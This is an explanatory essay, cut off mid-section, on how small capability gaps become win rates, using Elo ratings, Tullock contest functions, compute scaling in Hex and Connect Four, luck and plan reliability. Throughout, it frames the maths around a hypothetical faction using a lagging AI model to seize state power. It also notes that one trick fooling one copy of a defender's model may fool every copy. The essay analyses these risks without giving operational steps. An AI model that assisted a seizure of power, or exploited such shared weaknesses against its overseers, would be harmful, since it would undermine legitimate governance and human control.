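# How small AI capability gaps translate into win rates in adversarial contests

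## What does a gap in ability say about who will win?

When both sides of a conflict rely on AI, one side's system will usually be better than the other's. Long before AI existed, statisticians, economists and military theorists studied how much an advantage in ability raises a contestant's chance of winning, and most of the mathematics for the AI case comes from their work.

An attempt to seize power prompts the question. Suppose a group, perhaps a faction inside a government, makes the attempt with a model some months behind the best. The group may have stolen the model or built it in-house, or the model may be open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The defenders have a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. Their small lead might decide the contest, because the better system finds the better move at every turn. It's also possible that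 the outcome depends on chance and people, and that a few months' difference between models has little effect.

Both can be right about the same gap, because contests differ greatly in how strongly they reward an advantage. This is easiest to see in a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Chess is a pure example. A struggle for control of a state comes close because only one side can end up in charge, but a ruinous fight can leave both worse off.

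### From a rating gap to an expected score

Chess players measure ability with the Elo rating, a number for playing strength on a scale where the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. The expected score is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

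| Rating gap (points) | Expected score of the stronger player | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

A 50-point gap in Elo rating is small, about what a chess master gains from playing white, according to *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978). With a 400-point gap, the weaker player is still expected to score one point in every eleven games, counting a win as one point and a draw as half.

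The physicist Arpad Elo, who designed the system, observed that players have good and bad days. He assumed that a player's performances scatter around an average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points, and that whoever performs better on the day wins. The formula above uses a slightly different curve, the logistic, which the chess federations later adopted for their computer programs. The two curves agree to within roughly a percentage point up to a gap of about 350 points, but at 600 points the bell curve gives the weaker player a 1.7% chance and the logistic gives 3.1%. Elo thought the logistic might be closer to the truth for large gaps, but he had too few games between badly mismatched players to settle it, so a rating formula's estimate of a long shot's chances is uncertain.

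### Strength as a number of lottery tickets

The logistic formula is based on a simpler model, which gives each player a positive number called the Bradley–Terry strength. A player's chance of winning is their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the idea in 1928, for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). The model isn't specific to fighting. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sport as its most notable uses.

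Each player's chance of winning is their share of the two players' combined strength, so a player with a strength of three beats a player with a strength of one three times in four. An Elo rating puts strength on a logarithmic scale. In the version that *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) uses for game-playing AI, the rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, so every additional 400 points multiplies strength by ten. By Elo's own conversion, a world champion rated 2700 has about 17,780 times the strength of a novice rated 1000.

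Some contests work like this lottery. Suppose two sides score at random moments, one averaging three times an hour and the other once an hour, and the first to score wins. Hamilton and colleagues show that the faster side wins with probability 3/4, which is its share of the combined scoring rate. A race to find something hidden would have this structure if neither side's search helped or hindered the other's.

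The model also makes the strong assumption that odds multiply. In an example from Hamilton and colleagues, team F beats team G in two matches out of three, and G beats H in two out of three. F's odds against H must then be 2 × 2 = 4 to 1, so F beats H in four matches out of five. This assumption lets the model predict results between players who have never met. It also rules out any cycle in which F usually beats G, G usually beats H and H usually beats F, so no set of strengths can properly describe a contest that has such cycles.

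### How strongly a contest rewards an advantage

Bradley–Terry strengths come from results, so they already contain whatever the game does with a player's ability. People who ask about AI models usually start at the other end. They know that one system is somewhat faster, or scores somewhat higher on a test, and want to know what the lead is worth in a fight. Economists have a formula for that step. If the two sides bring abilities or resources a and b, the side with a wins with probability

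a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The exponent m is the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly it rewards an advantage. Hausken (2016) uses this term and also "contest intensity". The formula is named after the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the competition for favours such as a monopoly licence. Matros (2012) describes Tullock's model of a trial as a lottery with one-dollar tickets, in which a litigant who spends A against an opponent's B wins with probability A/(A + B), the case where m = 1. For any other m, setting the strengths equal to a^m and b^m turns the Tullock contest function into Bradley–Terry.

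A side with a 10% advantage (a = 1.1, b = 1) wins about 52% of contests at m = 1, 62% at m = 5 and 87% at m = 20. At m = 1, few observers would notice the advantage without a very long record. These win rates correspond to rating gaps of 17, 83 and 331 points, because m multiplies the gap.

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), in *Contest Functions*, treat the exponent m as a measure of noise. In the derivation they review, each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random shock, and the better performance wins. When the shocks vary widely, m is close to zero and the result is almost pure luck, but as the shocks vanish, m goes to infinity and the side with more effort always wins, however small its margin.

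A high m can also come from the rules. Suppose two sides play until one has won r more rounds than the other, and the stronger side's odds of winning each round are 1.1 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues derive that its odds of winning the whole contest are then 1.1^r to 1. Every sequence of rounds that ends with the stronger side r ahead has a mirror image that ends with the weaker side r ahead. The first sequence is 1.1^r times as likely as the second, because the stronger side wins r more rounds in it than the weaker side does and the remaining wins cancel out. If victory takes a lead of 20 rounds, a 52% chance of winning each round becomes an 87% chance of winning the contest.

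The disagreement about the usurper is largely about m. Someone who expects the frontier model to decide the outcome is probably imagining a long series of small engagements in which its lead adds up, while someone who expects luck and people to decide it is thinking of one or two noisy events, such as whether a particular general answers the phone. No formula can show which view is right, but researchers can estimate m from records of real contests, including battles.

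The Tullock formula also shows that extra resources can offset a worse model. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that each side's resources can be multiplied by a coefficient for their effectiveness. If the defenders' AI makes everything they do 10% more effective, a usurper who commits 10% more resources than the defenders has even odds. This holds at every value of m. In a decisive contest, a small shortfall in total effective resources greatly reduces a side's chance of winning, but the model is only one contribution to that total.

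### Ratios and differences

In Tullock's formula only the ratio of a to b matters, so 1,100 soldiers against 1,000 have the same chance as 110 against 100. Hirshleifer thought this wrong for many conflicts and proposed an alternative in which the difference matters:

1 / (1 + e^(k(b − a)))

Here e is about 2.718 and k corresponds to m in the ratio form. With k = 0.02, a side with 110 units against 100 wins 55% of the time, and a side with 1,100 against 1,000 wins 88%.

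One of his reasons was that a side that commits nothing loses everything in the ratio form, but in practice a country that surrenders usually keeps something. Another was that extra forces should matter most when the sides are nearly level, and the difference form's curve is steepest exactly at equality. The ratio form's steepest point, if it has one, comes while a side is still behind. He expected the ratio form to suit an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form to suit conflicts with places to hide, poor information and a victor who tires or loses focus.

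A struggle for political power has plenty of hiding places and poor information, so by these criteria it fits the difference form. This inference is weak, partly because the article is theory with little data behind it. The argument about surrender also works best when the formula gives a share of the spoils, which Hirshleifer allows as an alternative to a chance of victory, and a 7% share is of little use to someone who wants to rule a country.

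For AI, the choice between the two forms is mostly a question of units. Elo's formula is a difference form in ratings and a ratio form in strengths, because a rating is the logarithm of a strength. Jia and colleagues point out that the same logarithmic step links the two families in general. So we can't convert a "10% lead" on an index of AI capability into odds of winning without first checking, against actual results, whether equal ratios or equal differences on that index correspond to equal odds.

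### What a rating leaves out

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can hide how rarely the stronger side wins outright. An expected score of 76% could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses. Elo published results that show this effect in 4,795 games played in open tournaments in Milwaukee between 1961 and 1964. He grouped the games by rating gap, and the table gives five of his nine groups, with his counts converted to percentages.

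| Rating gap (points) | Games | Stronger player won | Drawn | Stronger player lost | Stronger player's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 327 | 43% | 25% | 32% | 56% |
| 101–150 | 862 | 56% | 20% | 24% | 66% |
| 201–250 | 775 | 71% | 15% | 14% | 78% |
| 301–350 | 462 | 82% | 8% | 9% | 87% |
| 401–500 | 139 | 91% | 4% | 4% | 94% |

The scores fit Elo's predictions well. His largest error was for gaps of 151 to 200 points, where he predicted that the stronger players would score 73% and they scored 70%. In the closest group, the stronger players scored 56% but won fewer than half of their games, and the rest of their score came from draws. The value of a draw depends on what each side needs, so a stalemate may be as good as a victory for a government that only has to stay in office but may amount to defeat for a usurper.

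Contest theorists can model stalemate as a separate outcome. In one version described by Jia and colleagues, a constant s is added to the bottom of the fraction, like raffle tickets that nobody owns. With strengths of 1.1 and 1 and s = 1, the stronger side wins 35% of the time, the weaker side wins 32%, and nobody wins 32%.

A rating also doesn't show why a player wins, because it is calculated only from results. After each event, the player gains or loses points in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. If a player's expected score is 76% and the federation multiplies the difference by 10, a win adds 2.4 points and a loss subtracts 7.6. Deep preparation, steady nerves and a talent for endgames all affect the rating in the same way, so nobody can tell from the rating how much each contributed. If the next contest depends on nerves but not on preparation, the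 old rating may be a poor guide.

For the same reason, a rating holds only within one pool of players under one set of rules. The regulations that Elo reprints generally admitted only games played no faster than 46 moves in two hours, so the ratings described chess at that speed. Ratings from different pools cannot be compared. Lecture slides from the University at Buffalo put the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, at 1704 on an Elo scale for their league, but a chess player rated 2000 does not outrank them. The statistician Nate Silver built the football scale by starting all 32 teams at 1500 and applying the updating rule to past results. Its range is only about 1300 to 1700, so even the worst team has roughly one chance in eleven against the best. Chess ratings span a far wider range. Part of the reason must be that the football league contains only professionals, while chess federations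 also rate novices; another part may be that a football game leaves more to luck. We cannot tell from the ratings alone how much each explanation contributes, and the same difficulty arises when someone applies the rating gap between two AI models in one kind of contest to another kind.

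## How much does extra computing power buy in board games, and when does it stop paying?

Researchers can build two board-game players that differ only in how much computing power, or compute, went into them, and have them play each other thousands of times. Much of this work uses AlphaZero, a method from the company DeepMind in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, and the network learns to imitate the moves the search recommends.

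### Twice the compute in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Draws are impossible, and a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules.

Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each pair of snapshots for the same board size played 1,024 games, half with each colour. Jones set the zero of the rating scale at the level of MoHex, an older program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

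On every board size, the best rating for a given amount of training compute followed the same pattern. At first, extra compute didn't improve play, and the programs did no better than chance. The rating then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until the programs played perfectly and it levelled off. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

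Jones's rule of thumb is that, while extra compute still improves play, a player needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two games in three. The fitted slope implies a slightly higher win rate, since doubling compute adds 150 Elo points, enough to win 70% of games. Ratings can mislead when players beat each other in a cycle, so Jones also rated every snapshot by its games against a single top player. Those results were noisier and gave a slope of 600 points per tenfold increase in compute, or a 74% win rate for a doubling.

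### From a straight line to a power of compute

These results translate directly into the Tullock formula for contests. Suppose a player's rating r rises by c points for every tenfold increase in compute C:

r = c · log₁₀(C) + constant

Because a rating is 400 times the logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength S, dividing by 400 gives

log₁₀(S) = (c/400) · log₁₀(C) + constant

Raising 10 to the power of each side turns the sum into a product and the coefficient into an exponent:

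S = K · C^α, where α = c/400

The constant K is the same for both players, so it cancels when we divide one player's strength by the sum of both. Player A therefore beats player B with probability

C_A^α / (C_A^α + C_B^α)

This is Tullock's formula, with compute as the resource and α as the exponent that sets decisiveness. Economists usually have to assume the exponent's value, but here it comes from the slope of a line on a graph.

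Neumann and Gros, who set out this link, measured the exponent by rating 1,326 AlphaZero agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate quarters of the board. The exponent for compute was 0.55 in both games when each network was the best size for its compute budget. By their calculation, Jones's data give an exponent of about 1.3 for Hex. They don't know why it is so much higher, but they suggest that the cause could be the games themselves or the design of the networks, since Jones varied the networks' depth as well as their width.

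In Connect Four, a player with twice its rival's compute has 2^0.55 = 1.46 times the rival's strength, so the rival wins 1/(1 + 1.46), or 41%, of the points. In Hex, the strength ratio is 2^1.3 = 2.46, and the rival wins 29%. The table gives the stronger side's expected score for other compute advantages.

| Compute advantage | Connect Four and Pentago (α = 0.55) | α = 1 | Hex (α = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
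| 1.1 times | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| 2 times | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| 10 times | 78% | 91% | 95% |
| 100 times | 93% | 99% | 99.7% |

To score 90% of the points, a player needs about 5 times its opponent's compute in Hex and about 54 times in Connect Four.

The same formula can convert a lag in months into an expected score. As a hypothetical example, if the compute behind frontier models grew fivefold a year and nothing else improved, a model six months behind would have 45% of the frontier's compute. Its expected score would be 39% with the Connect Four exponent and 26% with the Hex exponent. Nobody has measured the exponent for a coup, so these figures only illustrate how much the expected score depends on it.

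### Why two-thirds?

Jones noticed that the Hex result resembles a simple game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. In general, n draws beat m draws with probability n/(n + m). The odds of winning are therefore the compute ratio raised to an exponent of exactly 1, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 400 Elo points.

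Jones suggested that perhaps a Hex player in effect has a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, and whoever finds the better strategy wins. Jones treated the model's match with the Hex results as a coincidence until someone checked other games. The exponents for Connect Four and Pentago are well below 1, so the model doesn't hold for board games in general, though it remains a useful benchmark.

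In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) used the 400-point slope as a baseline for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a long task with tools. They proved that the slope holds for repeated independent attempts at any task with continuous scores, however the scores are distributed. They then gave four agents, running models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) for each of fourteen open-ended problems. At each budget, they rated each agent's best solution so far.

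Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in compute, so they were benefiting from building on their earlier work. At the largest budgets, with all the problems pooled, every agent had fallen below that rate and would have gained more by starting afresh. On one packing puzzle, three separate sessions beat a single long one by 264 points using the same total number of tokens. The agents could not interfere with one another's work, and compute might have a different effect in contests where opponents can.

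Straight-line fits are common. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a straight line even to tasks without an opponent, by comparing agents in simulated two-player games.

### Thinking longer instead of training more

A side with a less well-trained program can also use more compute during the game by searching more positions before each move. In 9×9 Hex, Jones found that a program with a tenth of the training compute could play equally well by searching about fifteen times as much.

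Extra search helps a usurper who has a lagging model and plenty of chips. But the extra computation must be repeated for every move, and each network's rating flattened as its search grew. A weak enough network could not reach the top rating by searching more, at least within the range that Jones tested.

### Where the curve goes flat

Saturation, the point past which more ability no longer improves results, is easiest to see in games that a computer can play perfectly. In Connect Four, the ratings that Neumann and Gros measured followed the straight line until the agents were within about 10 points of a perfect player. More compute could only have closed that gap, and a 10-point gap gives the perfect player an expected score of 51.4%.

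Jones's best Hex programs likewise split their games evenly with MoHex. The player who moves first in Hex can always force a win, so when two perfect players meet, each wins the games it starts. Between such players, a hundredfold advantage in compute, which gives a 99.7% win rate in the table, makes no difference to the result.

Extra compute can also stop helping well before play is perfect. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero on checkers and on Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Ratings rose with network size up to a point, and then larger networks played worse. Games of both kinds tend to converge on a small set of endings, so the same late positions recur in the training data. The larger networks became better at these positions, which matter little, but worse at the far more important early ones. In Oware, other training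 settings produced higher ratings, so the networks had not reached the best possible play.

### Draws between chess engines

No one has solved chess, but the best engines seem to be close to perfect play when they start from a level position. Organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) say that strong, closely matched engines with plenty of time would draw nearly 90% of games from balanced openings. At that draw rate, an engine that won all the remaining games would score only 55%, which corresponds to a gap of 35 Elo points.

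A hobbyist's experiment shows the returns to compute shrinking as engines improve. In rebel13.nl's *Time odds matches*, several engines played against copies of themselves that had two seconds per move instead of one. The extra second was worth 68 Elo points to Dragon 2.0, which drew 73% of its games, but only 38 to the stronger Stockfish 14, which drew 84%. The Stockfish copy with twice the time scored 55.4%, which, given the draw rate, means it won about 13% of games and lost under 3%.

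If 95 of 100 games end in draws, one engine may take the title by three wins to two, which could easily be luck. Organisers therefore make the engines start from openings that favour one side, and each engine plays each opening once with each colour. Ideally, the better engine wins from the favoured side and draws from the other.

The openings have to be very lopsided. Jeroen Noomen, who chooses them for the superfinal, wrote in Chessdom's *TCEC S22 Superfinal starts today* that any line the engine Leela Chess Zero scored below +0.30 was almost certain to end in a draw. For the 2025 match, he picked positions scored around 1.00, on the edge between a win and a draw, according to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025). Traditional engines score the normal starting position at 0.15 to 0.20, although engines' scales differ.

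The results below, for five of the superfinals that Stockfish won, come from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

| Season | Opponent | Stockfish won | Drawn | Stockfish lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (2018) | Houdini | 20 | 78 | 2 | 59–41 |
| 16 (2019) | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 | 54.5–45.5 |
| 22 (2022) | KomodoDragon | 28 | 63 | 9 | 59.5–40.5 |
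| 27 (2024–25) | Leela Chess Zero | 35 | 47 | 18 | 58.5–41.5 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59–41 |

Draws fell by more than half, but Stockfish's score was exactly the same in 2026 as in 2018. The opponents were different, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, it fits a risk Noomen acknowledged, that in a very lopsided opening the engine with the better side wins, so the two engines just trade wins. Fewer draws don't necessarily mean that skill matters more. Skill matters most when the starting position is close to the boundary between two results. The same may be true of a struggle for power, where a slightly better model may change nothing if the army has already chosen a side.

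Even among top engines, how much a gap matters depends on what we count. According to the Stockfish project, version 17.1 gained up to 20 Elo points on its predecessor, which corresponds to a score of 53%. In the same tests, it won nearly twice as many pairs of games as it lost. This ratio makes the advantage look much larger because it leaves out tied pairs, which are most of the pairs between engines this similar.

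### A lead that vanishes or lasts

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this dependence on the measure. It compares two hypothetical developers that both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Only one also increases its spending exponentially, so its effective compute grows faster. The paper calls a measure of performance "meek" if the difference between the developers eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

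Any measure that has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows is meek, because it must level off, and the slower developer eventually reaches the level part too. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, though the proof also requires the growth to be reasonably regular. An Elo rating that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute grows faster than that, so it is mighty.

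A win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%, so it understates large gains in strength. Bradley–Terry strength has no such limit in a game without draws or a reachable ceiling on skill. Suppose that strength is proportional to compute (an exponent of 1), that the frontier developer's compute grows fivefold a year while another developer's doubles, and that both start level with an opponent who never improves.

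| Year | Frontier against the fixed opponent | Slower developer against the fixed opponent | Frontier against slower developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 67% | 71% |
| 2 | 96% | 80% | 86% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 94% | 98% |
| 8 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

By the eighth year, the two models perform almost equally well against the fixed opponent, yet the frontier model beats the other model nearly every time they play each other. Human chess players are like the fixed opponent. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, a cheap smartphone can now defeat a world champion, so a better engine has no further advantage against humans.

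For a usurper, then, it matters whether the opponent changes. An old software flaw that nobody has repaired is a fixed opponent, so a lagging model that can exploit it is as good as a frontier one. The lead can persist or grow against defenders who use a frontier model to repair flaws and answer each attack. Even against a fixed opponent, convergence can take a long time. In the table, the difference is 17 percentage points after one year and still 16 after two.

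The framework doesn't cover contests in which only rank counts. If a government gives a contract to whichever model performs best, the frontier developer wins it even when its lead has become tiny, because second place earns nothing. A seizure of power also has one winner, but rank alone decides it only if the better side is certain to win. For contests affected by chance, Fogelson and colleagues suggest using win rates or Elo ratings to estimate each side's expected outcome. In those contests, a tiny lead raises the chance of winning only slightly unless the contest is extremely decisive.

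## How do chance and the length of a contest change the odds?

Hex, Connect Four and chess have no dice or hidden cards, so the only luck in them comes from variation in how well each player plays. Most other contests involve far more luck. Luck lowers the win rate that a given advantage produces, but playing many rounds can raise it again, sometimes to near certainty.

### How luck flattens the curve

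Suppose a coin toss replaces every second game between two players. A player rated 400 Elo points above the opponent would normally score 91%. With the coin tosses, that player scores 91% in half of the games and 50% in the other half, or about 70% overall. Even a player who won every real game would score only 75%.

Noise in the Tullock formula (a low exponent) also flattens the curve, but a big enough advantage still brings the win rate close to 100%. No advantage helps, however, when something unrelated to ability decides the contest. If there is a 20% chance that, say, a leader's sudden illness decides a struggle for power at random, even a vastly better AI can't win more than 90% of the time.

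Three economists at Heidelberg University, Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler, used Elo ratings to measure how much luck a game contains. Ratings should bunch together in a game of pure luck, because nobody can stay ahead for long, while skill spreads them out. *Measuring skill and chance in games* (2020) uses data from more than four million online games of chess, poker and skat, a German card game. The economists calculated separate ratings for chess, poker and skat, tuning the updating rule to predict results as accurately as possible. They also replaced every other chess result with a coin toss to create a benchmark for a game that is half luck. The rating spreads in the table come from Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020), and the win rates are calculated with Elo's formula.

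| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Win rate of a player one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | over 170 | 73% or more |
| Chess with every other result a coin toss | 45 | 56% |
| Poker and skat | at most 30 | at most 54% |

Poker and skat both fall below the half-random chess, so the economists classed them as mostly luck. German courts treat poker as a game of chance but have counted skat as a game of skill since 1906.

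The spread of ratings also depends on who plays. Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, found ratings slightly closer together in tournaments with a $60 stake than in otherwise identical ones with a $3.50 stake. He suggested that players at the higher stake may be more alike because they have more experience. Two AI models released a few months apart may also be alike, so close results between them don't prove that luck dominates the contest.

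Professional sport shows a similar range. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, used a decade of betting odds to estimate the strength of every team in four North American leagues, then simulated games between random pairs at neutral venues. The better team's median chance of winning was 67% in basketball, 64% in American football, 57% in ice hockey and 56% in baseball.

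### How repetition steepens it again

A side that wins 64% of single games, the equivalent of a 100-point rating gap, wins a best-of-nine series 81% of the time. To get this figure, imagine that the sides play all nine games even after one has clinched the series, and add up the chances that the favourite wins five, six, seven, eight or nine of them:

23% + 27% + 21% + 9% + 2% ≈ 81%

The favourite's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of games, but the random scatter around it grows only with the square root of that number, so the lead exceeds the scatter in a long enough series.

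| Chance of winning one game | Best of 9 | Best of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% |
| 55% | 62% | 84% |
| 64% | 81% | 99.8% |

An 81% win rate corresponds to a gap of 253 Elo points, so a best-of-nine match effectively multiplies the original gap by about two and a half. A best-of-101 match multiplies small gaps by about eight. The multiplier grows roughly with the square root of the number of games, so doubling it takes about four times as many games. A larger exponent m in the Tullock formula has the same effect as a longer match.

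Offsetting luck through repetition therefore takes many games. Lopez and colleagues calculated that baseball's playoffs would need series of about 75 games in every round to favour the best teams as reliably as basketball's best-of-seven format does. Simple arithmetic supports this, since a favourite with a 67% chance of winning each game wins a best-of-seven series 83% of the time, and one with a 56% chance wins a best-of-75 series 85% of the time. In poker, according to Heidelberg University, a player one standard deviation better than an opponent has a 75% chance of being ahead after about a hundred games. Luck is also why poker matches between language models have to be long.

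### Fighting until one side runs out

Many struggles have no fixed number of rounds and end when one side has nothing left. Suppose that each side starts with 50 units of something, that every exchange transfers one unit from the loser to the winner, and that the stronger side wins 51% of exchanges. To ruin its opponent, a side must get 50 exchanges ahead, so the rule for a contest with a required lead applies. The stronger side's odds in each exchange are 51 to 49, and its odds of winning the whole struggle are

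(51/49)^50 ≈ 7.4 to 1

That is an 88% chance. With 100 units each, the odds are 55 to 1, or a 98% chance. With 10 units each, the chance is 60%.

The Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens published a version of this problem in 1657. Two players start with 12 points each and throw three dice. The first player takes a point from the second when the dice total 11, and the second takes a point from the first when they total 14. Three dice make 11 in 27 ways and 14 in 15 ways, so the first player wins 64% of the throws that count, like the favourite in the best-of-nine. But the odds that the first player takes all the second's points before losing their own are (27/15)^12, or about 1,157 to 1.

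Larger reserves can make up for lower ability, but it can take a lot of them to offset even a small edge. If each side were equally likely to win an exchange, a side with 17 of the 100 units would have a 17% chance of ruining the other. If that side wins 51% of exchanges, its chance rises to 50%.

All of this depends on units changing hands. If each exchange instead destroys one of the loser's units, the first side to lose 50 is finished. That is equivalent to a best-of-99 series, which a side with a 51% chance of winning each exchange wins only 58% of the time. When units are transferred, a side that is behind can win them back, so the contest lasts longer, about 1,900 exchanges on average, and a small edge has more exchanges in which to add up. Territory and supporters can change hands like this, but ammunition can't.

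Lambrecht's poker data allow a rough test of the ruin formula, because poker chips also pass from one player to the other. He compared two-player Texas Hold'em tournaments in which each player started with 1,500 chips with faster ones in which each started with 500. His ratings implied that a player at the 99th percentile had a 66.9% chance of beating one at the 1st percentile in the longer format and a 54.4% chance in the shorter one. Under the ruin formula, cutting both stakes to a third should reduce the odds to their cube root, which turns 66.9% into 56%. That is close to the 54.4% he found, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because the faster tournaments also gave players less time to think and attracted a different pool of players.

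Those two players would have to play 5 long tournaments, or 59 short ones, for the better player to have a 75% chance of winning most of them.

### When one shock hits every round

The calculations for a series and for ruin assume that the edge is constant, that rounds are independent, and that neither side changes its behaviour as results come in. When these assumptions fail, repeating the contest may help the stronger side much less.

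The 64% favourite might win 84% of games on good days and 44% on bad days, with the two equally common. If every game falls on a different day, the favourite still wins 81% of best-of-nine series. If one day's form lasts for a whole series, it wins 99% of series on good days and 36% on bad days, which averages 67%, three percentage points more than its win rate in a single game. Very long series would be worse for the favourite than a single game, because it would win nearly all of them on good days and lose nearly all of them on bad days, so its overall win rate would fall towards 50%.

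When a defender runs thousands of copies of one frontier model, a trick that fools one copy may fool every copy. An attacker who finds such a trick could win thousands of apparently separate exchanges for the same reason.

Statisticians have a formula for how much such dependence costs. As *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) applies it to repeated answers from language models, n attempts with a correlation of ρ between any two are worth only

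n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent attempts when we want to know the average result. In the example of good and bad days, ρ is about 0.17, so nine games are worth fewer than four independent ones. However many games the sides play, they are never worth more than about six.

Repeated runs by the same AI are strongly correlated, so an agent that fails at a task once will probably fail at it again. The evaluation group METR had AI agents attempt each of 228 tasks, mostly in software, several times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call it "certainly wrong" to treat all these results as independent. They found that 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, when independence would predict about 60% (cited in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). These tasks have no opponent. In a contest, an opponent might make an agent's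 results less uniform by varying its moves, or might keep exploiting the same weakness.

People also react to the score. Economists who study contests with several battles have long described a discouragement effect, in which early results reduce later effort. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) mentions presidential primaries as an example. In the extreme case, whoever loses the first game gives up, so the favourite wins the best-of-nine only 64% of the time, the same as a single game. A loser can also learn from defeat and return with better tactics, which would reduce the edge that the formulas assume is constant.

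### Plans that need every step to work

Repeated rounds help the stronger side when the results are added together, but they hurt any side that has to win every round. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) models sport with a fixed probability that the weaker team wins any match. If that probability is one in four, the best of 64 teams in a knockout tournament wins all six rounds only 18% of the time.

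A plan with several necessary steps works the same way. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. At 80% a step, it succeeds 11% of the time, so a moderate difference in reliability makes one planner about three times as likely to succeed. Reliability can matter more than the quality of either side's best move, particularly if a usurper has to complete every step and the defenders need to stop only one.

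Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a plan can be. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and at 99.5% it has an even chance of completing 138. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps, though the second could carry out plans twice as long.

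To test whether real models behave like this, Sinha and colleagues gave them a task that required no planning. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number, and had to keep a running total as the experimenters named one word after another. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. When the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing, the larger ones lasted considerably longer than the smaller ones, but even the best of these open-weight models fell below a 50% chance of a flawless run within 15 turns.

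The models did worse than a constant error rate would predict. When the experimenters inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem.

Researchers still disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant over a long, realistic task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that it does, which would make success rates fall exponentially as tasks get longer. He changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton's new analysis of METR's data.

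Zhao then showed that the curve Hamilton had analysed can't establish whether the risk of failure declines during a task, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within each task is constant. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and Zhao found no evidence in them of a declining risk for any model. For five frontier models in METR's earlier data release, the runs suggested that the risk rises over at least part of a task. The results for the newer release depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times, and the whole analysis relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

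The same mixing affects the ten-step calculation. Suppose half of a planner's schemes have a 98% chance of success at each step and the other half have an 82% chance. The average is still 90%, but 48% of the schemes succeed rather than 35%, because most of the easier ones get through all ten steps. Shared luck therefore makes a plan with many steps more likely to succeed, although it lowers the favourite's chance of winning a long series.

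Second chances help more. If the planner notices each failure and can retry that step once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, and the whole plan works 90% of the time. For the planner with an 80% success rate per step, the whole plan's success rate rises from 11% to 66%. A lagging model that can retry failed steps can therefore succeed more often than a frontier model that can't. An attacker who can retry without penalty has this advantage.

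### Races

In a race, finishing a close second is worth no more than finishing last. High-frequency traders run such races all day. When a share price moves, offers at the old price are briefly out of date, and the first firm to reach the exchange can take them at a profit unless their owners cancel them first.

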